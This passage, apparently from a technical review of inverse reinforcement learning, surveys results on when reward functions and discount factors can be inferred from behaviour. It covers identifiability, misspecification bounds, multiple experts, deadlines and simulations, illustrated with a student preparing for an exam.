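If a person's preferences can reverse over time, an observer also has to work out how the person responds to the reversal. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they want to join. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. Skalse and Abate distinguish a naive person, who joins and never exercises, a sophisticated person, who foresees this and doesn't join, and a resolute person, who joins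 and exercises. All three have the same reward function and the same discount curve. An observer who sees someone walk past the gym can't tell whether they dislike exercise or expect that they wouldn't exercise after joining.

### A reward that fits at every discount factor

The student who loves learning doesn't need to look ahead at all. Whatever she does tonight, her pleasures on later evenings will be the same, so even at γ = 0 she would behave as she does. Cao and colleagues' main formula implies that every softmax policy has a short-sighted reading of this kind. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, they prove that exactly one reward function produces π and makes v the value function:

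r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here "value" includes the bonus for randomness that leads to softmax choice. The n numbers v(s) are the n missing unknowns from the count above, and they determine how an action's advantage is split between present and future reward.

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere. Only the first term is left, so the reward for an action is σ times the logarithm of its probability. We can check this directly. A softmax chooser's value satisfies

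V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

If the value of every next state is zero, Q(s, a) is σ log π(a | s), and the sum becomes the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so V(s) is zero in every state, as assumed. The discount factor γ only multiplies this zero value, so the same reward function fits at every γ.

Thirty days before the exam, with γ = 0.99 and σ = 5, the student studies on about 85% of evenings. The log-policy reward is about −0.8 for studying and −9.3 for going out. This gap of 8.5 units is the one we found earlier by discounting her exam marks, but under the log-policy reward, all of it comes from how she feels about tonight.

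If rewards may depend on actions, we can therefore always explain someone's behaviour without assuming they care about the future. Someone who pays into a pension every month may like paying into it. More data of the same kind can't rule this out, because the formula reproduces whatever frequencies we observe.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the policy, takes its logarithm to get the log-policy reward, and then uses further assumptions to convert this into a more meaningful reward function. The paper also shows that the conversion is unnecessary when comparing two policies in the same environment at the same discount factor, because the log-policy reward already gives the right difference in value. The log-policy reward can fail when either the environment or the discount factor changes, so it would be adequate for judging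 two driving styles on the same road but not for advising someone whose circumstances are about to change.

Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator, citing as an example the maximum-entropy approach that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. This seems too strong for the taxi study. In that model, the chance that a driver takes a turn depends on the cost of the whole route that follows, so the driver does look ahead.

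We can exclude the log-policy reward by requiring rewards to depend only on the state. A person with γ = 0 would then have no reason to prefer any action, because all actions earn the same immediate reward. Cao and colleagues give a condition under which a reward function of this form exists, and another under which it is unique up to a constant, provided we know γ. But the restriction doesn't determine γ. In their condition, γ appears only as a multiplier of the value function, so halving γ and doubling every value fits the same choices, with a different reward function. For example, every reward in the table at the start of this section belongs to a state, either having the 4 units or having the prize, and four discount factors still fit.

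### The same values under two known discount factors

Cao and colleagues' best-known result shows how a second person can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two people have the same reward function but discount by γ₁ and γ₂, and we know both numbers. The formula applies to each of them, with unknown value functions v₁ and v₂, and must give the same reward. For every state and action, therefore,

σ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = σ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

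This gives n × k equations for 2n unknowns. If enough of the equations are independent, they determine the reward function up to a constant. Behaviour cannot reveal the constant because adding it to the reward raises the value of every plan equally. The same argument works for two people with the same discount factor in sufficiently different environments.

A second student shows why this helps. Suppose she has the same values as the first and a γ of 0.99. She starts 91 days before the exam if both students want marks, and 17 days before if both love learning for its own sake, so we can tell from her diary which they value. But we have to know how patient each student is and be sure that they want the same things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) keeps the shared reward function but treats the discount factors as unknown.

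*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test that a computer can run. The test puts the transition probabilities and discount factors into a matrix and checks its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For two people in the same environment, the test is whether their actions lead to sufficiently different places. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward function from two experts who differed only in their discount factors. They also recovered it from two experts with the same γ of 0.9 who differed in how often they slipped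 onto a neighbouring square.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate from real data. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations can be solvable but so sensitive that small errors in the observed frequencies produce large errors in the reward. Suppose two students both want good marks. The one with a γ of 0.951 starts studying 18 days before the exam, and the one with a γ of 0.95 starts 17 days before. In principle, an observer could tell from this gap that they aren't studying for love of learning, but one skipped evening would hide the gap.

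### What no number of people can reveal

Some parts of a reward function cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many people we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that full identification is impossible if the state includes an exogenous variable, which changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. The student's countdown to the exam is such a variable. Suppose she feels dread in the last week, equally whether she studies or goes out in the evening. She cannot change when those days come, so the dread lowers the value of every plan by the same amount and cannot be inferred from her choices.

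This does no harm if we only want to predict what she will do, and Rolland and colleagues' experiments support that. They added wind that pushes the agent one square in a random direction on their grid. No number of experts was enough to identify the reward function, but experts under four different wind distributions were enough to find the right behaviour under a new one. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, with random swings in productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward function. Two versions of the model were still enough to predict investment in a third with far larger swings.

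Similarly, if we observe two experts with different known discount factors in one environment, we can sometimes predict how an expert with any other discount factor would behave, even without fully identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an action that can be done before or after any other with the same result, such as an action that changes nothing. On their grid, moves have this property except at the edges, and the prediction still worked.

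However, a person's values have uses besides prediction. Age is also exogenous in most models of a life, and how good it is to be 70 rather than 30 would be part of what a person values. A machine that could slow ageing would need this information, though it is unnecessary for helping people with the choices they already have.

### Deadlines

If a person has a known deadline, comparing their behaviour at different times can replace a comparison with a second person. In the earlier choice between 4 units now and a prize in ten steps, the prize cannot arrive if everything ends in eight steps. If the person still waits half the time, they must enjoy the waiting, whereas a switch to taking the 4 units shows that they had been waiting for the prize.

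*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied when this kind of evidence is enough. Cao and colleagues extended its result to environments with random events and a known reward at the end. The reward function must not change over time, the person must be able to reach every state by the same moment, and the possible courses of action must differ enough in how long the person would spend in each state. In an example with three states, a deadline seven steps away is enough.

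Strict alternation breaks these conditions. Suppose a sailor always spends one month at sea and the next at home. We could add c units to every month at sea and subtract c/γ from every month at home, and the two would cancel after discounting. The sailor's choices during those months would stay the same, so we could never learn how much they like being at sea itself.

The requirements of a known end and repeated observation are hard to meet for a human life. Cao and colleagues note that we need many runs towards the same deadline to estimate how choices change as it approaches, and a person approaches retirement only once. The reward at the end must also include the continuation value, the value of everything the person expects after the record stops.

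### Restrictions on the reward

Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing part of the reward function in advance. They choose an action in each state, typically doing nothing, and set its reward to zero or some other known number. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that this gives a single reward function if we know γ. It also allows similar conditions, such as fixing the average reward over all actions in a state. In medicine, one could fix this average using past patients' recorded outcomes.

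A condition that looks harmless can determine which explanation fits. Suppose we know that an evening out is worth 10 to the student. On exam day her only action is to sit the exam, and an economist might set its reward to zero because there is no alternative to compare it with. The only reward function that then fits her diary is the one in which she loves learning and doesn't care about the exam. To get the other answer, the economist would have to enter the value of the exam by hand, which is what the study was meant to find out.

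A different restriction assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used a company's sales, its remaining capital and its new investment. They had only three weights to find instead of thousands of separate rewards, and in two versions of the model they identified all three exactly, even though the productivity swings had made the general reward function unidentifiable. This is a strong result if the list of features is right, but if we list only what the student does each evening and leave out her marks, we rule out the exam as a motive before reading her diary.

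### Choosing what to observe

So far the observer has not chosen which situations to observe, but some are far more informative than others. In the second choice we offered, the prize was 20 steps away. If it had been 11 steps away, then at σ = 1 a person with R = 5 would wait 47.8% of the time and a person with R = 4 would wait 50%. We would need roughly 2,000 choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At 20 steps, they would wait 31% and 50% of the time respectively, and about 30 choices would be enough.

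In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm make such decisions. The algorithm can ask an expert to demonstrate in any of a fixed set of environments. It first goes through them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. After that, it always picks the environment where a demonstration should most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward anywhere in the set shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only how long the first phase takes.

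In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods. In one test with 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three possible goals, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as simply rotating through the mazes did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than any other. Choosing among environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

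Villin and colleagues assume that the horizon and the amount of noise are known, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that assuming the wrong noise level adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Because the horizon is assumed, their method chooses environments to learn about the reward, not about how far ahead the expert looks. It also leaves a permanent error in any new environment that depends on something none of the available ones reveals.

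This limit matters a lot for human values, because researchers can change the friction under a robot arm in minutes but can't put a person through a second career to see what they do. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as their environment changes, which happens often in economic life, for example when someone loses a job or inherits money. We would then have to assume that the person's values stay the same and that they understand their new circumstances.

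### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

The results above all assume that at least part of the behavioural model is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner includes discounting and horizon, along with every bias and mistake. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

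Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching the person in more environments need not help, although it does help with the ambiguities that Cao and colleagues resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

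Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a planner that maximises only the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This pair is the short-sighted reading again, for somebody who never chooses at random.

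We can also reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible account of a person and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of what it is given. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the student wants to pass her exam or wants to fail it and plans so badly that she acts as if she wanted to pass.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible account is usually much more complex than the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture and support it by pointing out how much detail an accurate description of human bias would need. It is less convincing for the student, because "50 units per chapter, discounted at 0.95 a day" can be written as a very short program. But we can still get the short-sighted reading by adding an instruction to that program to compute her policy and reward whatever it does. The sensible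 account is then shorter by the length of that instruction, and a change of programming language could reverse so small a difference.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that nobody waits ten steps for the sake of waiting.

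## Theory: how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed discount is slightly off

An observer who sets γ to 0.96 for a person whose real discount factor is 0.95 has no guarantee of inferring nearly the right reward function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that, for the usual behavioural models, any error in γ removes the guarantee that the inferred reward makes exactly the same policies optimal as the true one. They still thought that if the two discount factors were close, the resulting policies would "presumably be similar". In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that close discount factors do not guarantee similar policies.

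### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of how much the preferences they imply differ. Suppose someone has a single choice between careers in medicine, law and music, and values them at 2, 1 and 0. Values of 20, 10 and 0 are numerically far from these but give the same preferences, even between gambles. Values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are very close to values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, but they rank the careers in the opposite order.

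Skalse and Abate use a measure, STARC, that avoids both problems. They first remove whatever cannot affect how a reward function ranks policies, including potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that leaves the average reward unchanged. Of all the reward functions that differ only in these ways, they take the smallest and scale it to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their standardised versions, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the career choice, shaping can only add the same number to all three values, so standardising means subtracting their average and rescaling.

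| Values for medicine, law and music | Distance from (2, 1, 0) | How the preferences compare |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 | The same |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Same favourite, with the other two swapped |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | Indifferent between all three |
| 3, 0, 3 | 0.71 | Orthogonal |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | Opposite |

By Skalse and Abate's formula, reward functions 0.5 apart are at an angle of 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate describe such functions as nearly orthogonal, meaning that their rankings are almost unrelated, but orthogonal functions are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a poor score, because it is also the distance between any real preferences and complete indifference.

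We can use this distance to define robustness. A behavioural model is robust to a given mistake, within a tolerance ε, if, for any true reward function, every reward function that fits the person's behaviour under the model lies within ε of the true one. The model must also meet this standard when it is correct, and the person must never do anything that is impossible under the model.

In Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper, an observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ for a person whose real one is γ₂. If the two differ at all, the observer cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. The theorem covers people who always take the best action, people who choose by softmax, and maximum-causal-entropy agents, who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. It holds in any environment with at least one state where the person's action affects what happens next.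 An observer who ignored the behaviour and assumed the person was indifferent to everything would get a distance of exactly 0.5, unless the person really was indifferent.

### Where the error comes from

Potential shaping adds reward when a person enters a state and subtracts that amount divided by γ when they leave. If γ equals the person's discount factor, the two amounts cancel after discounting, so the shaping has no effect on behaviour.

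Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with three states. A person can go straight from the first to the last, or stop at the middle one on the way. For example, an observer might assume a γ of 0.96. A loan then adds 960 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.96, a loss of 1,000 at the next step counts for 960 now, so the detour is as attractive as before and the observer's model predicts the same behaviour with or without the loan. For a person with a γ of 0.95, however, the later loss counts for only 950, so the loan makes the detour 10 units more attractive, which is as much as the student gets from an evening out.

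In general, we can split the reward that shaping at γ₁ adds into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is shaping at γ₂, so it doesn't affect the choices of someone with that discount factor. The rest is an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for entering s′. In the example, Φ is 1,000 at the middle state and zero elsewhere, and the discount factors differ by 0.01, so the extra reward for entering the middle state is 10. If they differed by only 0.0001, a Φ of 100,000 would give the same extra reward. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the extra reward can outweigh everything the person cares about.

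This explains the failure when we judge the inferred reward at the person's own γ₂. Skalse and Abate show that judging it at another discount factor, such as γ₁, doesn't help. Consider a person whose true rewards consist only of loans at the rate set by γ₂. At γ₂ they are indifferent between all policies, so reversing the sign of every reward wouldn't change their behaviour. But at any other discount factor, the original and reversed rewards rank policies in opposite ways and are a distance of 1 apart. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so they must infer the same reward, which is at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

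The problem remains if we treat discounting as a chance that everything ends, because this moves the unknown number from γ into the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in those probabilities.

### Why a wrong noise level is different

An error in the softmax noise σ can be harmless, because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of reward to noise. If an observer assumes σ = 10 for a student whose σ is really 5, they will infer that an evening out is worth 20 and an evening of study earns 50 on exam day, instead of 10 and 25. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the distance from the true reward is 0. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that this is the only kind of error in the softmax model that still lets an observer recover the exact ranking of policies.

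Villin and colleagues rely on the same rescaling but require that the algorithm allow the rescaled reward. An observer who has fixed the value of an evening out at 10 units can adjust only the value of studying. From the student's choices 30 days before the exam, with γ at 0.99, the observer would infer that an evening of study brings in about 36 units instead of the true 25. Restricting the reward makes an otherwise harmless error harmful in this case, but it can have the opposite effect when the error is in γ.

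### How strict the test is

Skalse and Abate's definition concerns the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail. They note that we might avoid this result by restricting the set of reward functions to exclude such pairs. However, the set must still contain the true reward function, which they consider a real difficulty.

Their 2023 paper gives an example of a restriction that works. If we know that only one transition in the whole environment carries any reward, we can't add a loan, because a loan needs a second reward to pay it back. The paper adds that γ then no longer affects which policies are best. This is true if the results of actions are certain, but not always if they depend on chance. Suppose the only reward is a prize that the person can have now with probability one half, or for certain after nine more steps. At γ = 0.95 it is better to wait,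 and at γ = 0.9 it is better to gamble. The restriction also excludes most of what we would want to know about someone's values, because a person who cares about only one thing never has to trade it off against anything else.

The definition also covers every reward function that fits the behaviour, whereas a real algorithm returns only one. Suppose an algorithm always returns the smallest reward function that fits a softmax policy. By Cao and colleagues' formula, its answer changes smoothly with the assumed γ, and at the correct γ it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. For any particular person who isn't indifferent to everything, the error therefore shrinks to zero as the assumed γ approaches the true one, provided we judge the answer at the person's own γ. The three-state example is much less of a problem for this algorithm, because its selection rule doesn't favour adding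 a loan of 960.

However, people's real values may contain something like these loans. A night of drinking brings pleasure now and a hangover tomorrow. If someone with a daily γ of 0.95 goes drinking half the time, the pleasure might be worth 9.5 and the hangover −10, or 950 and −1,000. An algorithm biased toward small rewards will infer something like the first pair. This does no harm if we plan with the person's own γ. If we plan with 0.96, the night out has a net value of −0.1 in the first case and −10 in the second, so we need to know how large the pleasure and the hangover are.

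Another result in the 2024 paper suggests that the standard is too strict for most purposes. Even with the correct γ, a softmax observer whose estimate of the policy is very slightly off cannot guarantee any distance below 1. People who value the three careers at 0.02, 0.01 and 0 behave almost exactly like people with the opposite preferences, because both groups choose nearly at random. Mistaking one group for the other counts as the worst possible error, although neither group would mind much. Skalse and Abate say this example is not very worrying by itself, but they also show that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, since we can add shaping to a tiny reward function until it is large enough.

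In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper that brings these results together, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that a weaker standard might allow better guarantees. They also note that their analysis assumes unlimited data and that experiments on misspecification would be useful.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which small errors in the behavioural model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They describe the reward with a few unknown numbers, θ, and choose the θ that makes the observed actions most probable.

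Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, for any set of recorded actions there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose θ is far from the inferred one. To construct such a person, they add a strong bias towards exactly the recorded actions, and only for one value of θ. They consider this too contrived to occur in practice.

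To exclude such cases, they assume that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in θ is at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. This divergence is a standard way of comparing probability distributions, and c is a positive number that describes how strongly log-concave the probabilities are.

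For an error in γ, Hong and colleagues show that the difference in behaviour is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The last factor is the difference between the two effective horizons. It is 5 steps for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, but 50 steps for 0.98 and 0.99. The same gap of 0.01 therefore weakens the guarantee much more when the person is patient.

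The test used three small grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated traveller could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1, while avoiding lava. On 30% of moves, the traveller went in a direction it had not chosen. The observer assumed a γ of 0.98, but the traveller's real γ was lower, which made the waypoint more tempting. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose less than proportionally with the difference in behaviour, and small differences led to small errors.

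These results are much better than the theory guarantees. If the traveller's γ is 0.97, the formula limits the difference in behaviour to 500, and so the squared error to 1,000/c. The squared error could not have exceeded 4 anyway, because the observer considered only values between 1 and 4 for the goal. Unless c is above 250, the theorem does not lower that limit, and the evidence for stability comes from the experiment.

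Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As the observer's model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily. This is encouraging evidence about human error in general, but it does not test discounting, because the players' mistakes were about the game's physics.

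### Why the two papers disagree

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between values of θ, which can be small even for rewards with opposite rankings. They add that the analysis assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and leaves open whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They give an example on a 3 by 3 grid where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, and they warn that relying on the bound where its conditions fail could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

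For discounting, the assumption of a single best reward function matters most. Skalse and Abate's theorem relies on adding loans that the observer's data cannot rule out. In the grid experiment, the observer already knew the rewards of the waypoint and the lava and had to infer only the value of the goal, so no loan could be added. The experiment therefore uses one of the restricted sets of reward functions that Skalse and Abate say might escape their theorem, and the two papers are consistent.

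Which of them applies to a real study depends on how much of the reward function is free. If an observer learns a separate reward for every state, or trains a neural network to represent the reward, the data are consistent with loans of any size. The result then depends on the rule the algorithm uses to choose between reward functions that fit equally well, and researchers often pick that rule for convenience. They can check how much the rule matters by repeating the inference with a different one and a slightly different γ.

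If only a few numbers are unknown, we can calculate the effect of an error in γ. Suppose we know that the student who starts 17 days ahead values an evening out at 10 and studies only for the exam. With the correct γ of 0.95, we infer from her diary between 48 and 50 units per chapter. If we assume 0.96, we infer between 40 and 42. The error is moderate, but this result assumes that she doesn't enjoy the studying itself. If she did, her true reward function would be outside the set we had allowed.

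The error also compounds with delay. For a benefit d steps away, we misjudge the value by a factor of (γ₂/γ₁)ᵈ. If someone discounts by 0.97 a year and makes a sacrifice for a benefit 30 years later, assuming 0.96 would lead us to overestimate how much they value that benefit by 36%. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely, so the real gap could easily be larger. If we assumed 0.92, we would overestimate the value almost fivefold.

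The guarantee from Hong and colleagues also weakens as rewards get further away. In a softmax choice between two options, c is proportional to γ²ᵈ for a reward d steps away. At γ = 0.95, the bound on the squared error is about 60 times looser for a reward 50 steps away than for one 10 steps away, even if the person is equally undecided in both cases.

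## Simulations: inference when the true answer is known

In a simulation, researchers choose an agent's reward function and discount factor, generate its behaviour, and give an IRL algorithm only the behaviour. They can then compare the algorithm's answer with the truth, which nobody can do for a real person. Simulations can also show whether failures that theorists have proved possible occur in ordinary problems.

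### Experts who differ only in patience

Cao and colleagues showed that two people who share a reward function can be enough to identify it if we know their discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Jiayu Yao and colleagues don't assume that the discount factors are known. One of their motivating examples is intensive care, where doctors differ in how early they try to wean a patient off a ventilator. Yao and colleagues interpret early weaning as a sign of a short horizon, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition.

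Their smallest task has four states. From the start state, an agent can head directly for a state worth 10, which it reaches with probability 0.95 and where the run ends. It can instead stop on the way at a state worth 6, which it reaches with probability 0.9, or at one worth 7, which it reaches with probability 0.6, and collect the 10 one step later. When a move fails, the agent stays at the start state and tries again. An agent that always takes the best action heads directly for the 10 if γ is below 0.43, tries for the 6 first if γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and tries for the 7 first if γ is above 0.88.

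In the main test, the experts chose actions by softmax, with discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. Yao and colleagues tested discount factors in steps of 0.01 to see whether any reward function would reproduce the experts' policies exactly. When they used only two of the experts, they found such a reward function for every pair of unequal discount factors. Each of these roughly 10,000 pairs had its own reward function, unique up to a constant, so they could not tell from the experts' behaviour which pair was correct.

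They then tested how well these reward functions transferred. They generated 100 variants of the task, with random chances of success for each move and a random discount factor, and computed the best policy in each variant according to the learned reward. The error is the share of the attainable true value that this policy loses, averaged over the variants. About 40% of the reward functions had an error above 0.5. The rest did better, so a wrong pair of discount factors does not always ruin the result. But an observer with only the two policies could not tell whether the reward function they had found had a high or low error.

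With all three experts, the true combination of discount factors was the only one of about a million that passed. The same happened in two larger tasks. In one, agents choose between a small nearby reward and a large distant one, and in the other they can take a risky path along a cliff to reach a large reward.

### Why a third expert helps

With one expert, we can always make up for a wrong discount factor by changing the reward. Suppose the expert's real discount factor is γ* and we assume γ. If we add (γ* − γ)V(s′) to the reward for entering each state s′, where V is the expert's own value function, the expert's behaviour fits again. The added term puts the future value that our assumed γ leaves out into the immediate reward. If a student's γ is 0.95 and we assume 0.9, we add 5% of the value she places on each state to the reward for reaching it.

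A second expert with a different γ has a different value function, so needs a different addition. But the experts share one reward function, so a single addition has to work for all of them, which gets harder with each new expert. In the equations, each expert adds one condition for every action in every state, but only one new unknown per state, the value they place on that state.

In the smallest task, the agent's actions make no difference once it has left the start, so each expert provides only six distinct equations: three for the actions at the start and one for each of the other states. The unknowns are the four rewards and each expert's four values. Two experts therefore give 12 equations in 12 unknowns, and three give 18 equations in 16 unknowns. With the two extra equations, most combinations of discount factors lead to a contradiction.

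However, this count treats the discount factors as given. If we include them, three experts give 18 equations in 19 unknowns, so other combinations almost certainly fit exactly too. A search in steps of 0.01 would nearly always miss these, because their discount factors would rarely all be multiples of 0.01. It could still find the true values, since Yao and colleagues had chosen multiples of 0.01. The count is more favourable in the larger tasks, where the agent's actions matter in many states.

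### How the two algorithms search

Yao and colleagues also built two algorithms that search for the reward function and the discount factors together. In both, an outer layer proposes a set of discount factors, and an inner layer searches for the best reward function given that set and returns a score. The outer layer uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next set. This took at most about 100 trials instead of a million.

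The first algorithm is for experts who always take the best action. It extends Ng and Russell's method of making the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. When Yao and colleagues added up the margins for all three experts, the algorithm gave two of them the same discount factor, so no reward function could explain why they behaved differently. The corrected version first finds the states in which the experts can be told apart, then makes the smallest margin in those states as wide as possible.

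The second algorithm is for softmax experts. IRL researchers usually choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, with later steps discounted by γ. If γ is also unknown, changing it changes how much each step counts, and Yao and colleagues prove that the pair of reward and γ that scores best on this measure can fail to reproduce the experts' behavior. Their algorithm instead checks how closely each candidate pair matches the experts' discounted visits to each state, and accepts a pair once the mismatch is small enough.

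Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience in all three tasks, but they did not recover the true discount factors. In the smallest task, the softmax algorithm returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 for true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The middle expert has an effective horizon of two steps, but the estimate implies a horizon of between five and six. None of the softmax algorithm's nine estimates was below the true value.

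These errors can arise even if only the true values fit exactly, because the algorithm also accepts approximate fits, and there are many more of those. Anyone working with real records would have to accept approximate fits too, since a finite record gives only approximate frequencies.

The learned rewards transferred well in the two larger tasks, with errors of 0.04 or less. In the smallest task the softmax algorithm's error was 0.21, which the paper attributes to a wrong reward for the starting state. The algorithm could easily get this reward wrong because an agent whose move fails at the start gets that state's reward plus γ times its value, so a lower reward can offset a higher γ.

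### What the shared reward function assumes

All of this depends on the experts wanting the same things. Suppose a student with a γ of 0.95 cares more about her exam than Anna does, so that each evening of study is worth 50 units to her on exam day, and she starts 31 days ahead. If the algorithm assumes that each evening is worth only 25 units, as it is for Anna, it will attribute the early start to patience and infer a γ of about 0.971. It would also infer the same discount factor for Anna and Carla, because their diaries are identical, even though their true discount factors differ.

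The doctors in the motivating example might differ in more than patience. One who weans patients early may care as much about next month as a colleague does, but worry more about the harm ventilators do. With human values, both rewards and horizons normally vary, but Yao and colleagues describe the shared reward as a first step and leave that case for later work.

### When a shorter horizon predicts better

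The bound from Xu and colleagues suggested that setting γ too low can help an algorithm copy an expert from few demonstrations, because the algorithm then has fewer policies to choose from. A small example shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose we know which action brings the highest immediate reward in each state, but not the size of any reward. At γ = 0, the only optimal policy is to take that action in every state. As γ rises, later rewards can outweigh immediate ones, so more policies are optimal for some reward function. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of such policies as γ approaches 1, using an environment designed for the purpose. With ten states and four actions, the bound is 196,830 of the 1,048,576 possible policies. In any environment, the number can only grow with γ. If the algorithm has seen the expert in only a few states, many of these policies will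 match the expert's observed actions and differ elsewhere. The algorithm may overfit by picking a policy that matches those actions by accident.

This argument depends on the restriction on rewards. If the reward for every action can take any value, any policy can be optimal even at γ = 0, as in the short-sighted readings described earlier, so a shorter horizon does not rule out any policy.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks. Two were grids, one with 100 squares and four goals, the other with 225 squares and six goals. In the other two, the reward for a square depended on which objects were nearby, and the formula was linear in one task and nonlinear in the other. They generated ten random environments for each task and varied how much of the expert's behaviour the algorithm could see. They varied the discount factor in Ng and Russell's method, and a fixed number of steps in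 the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had used for taxi routes.

The cross-validation used 80% of the recorded actions to learn a reward at each of 20 randomly drawn values of γ, and the remaining 20% to choose among those values. It selected the γ whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest held-out states. This worked almost as well as choosing γ by knowing what the expert does in every state, and it led to fewer mistakes than using the true γ of 0.99.

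The best γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks, however much data the algorithm had. With very few demonstrations, it was fairly high, because a reward that affects behaviour far from it lets the algorithm guess what the expert would do in states it has never seen. For example, if we see a traveller take two steps towards a goal, we can also guess their route from the far corner. With a moderate amount of data, the best γ fell because avoiding overfitting mattered more, and with plenty of data it rose again.

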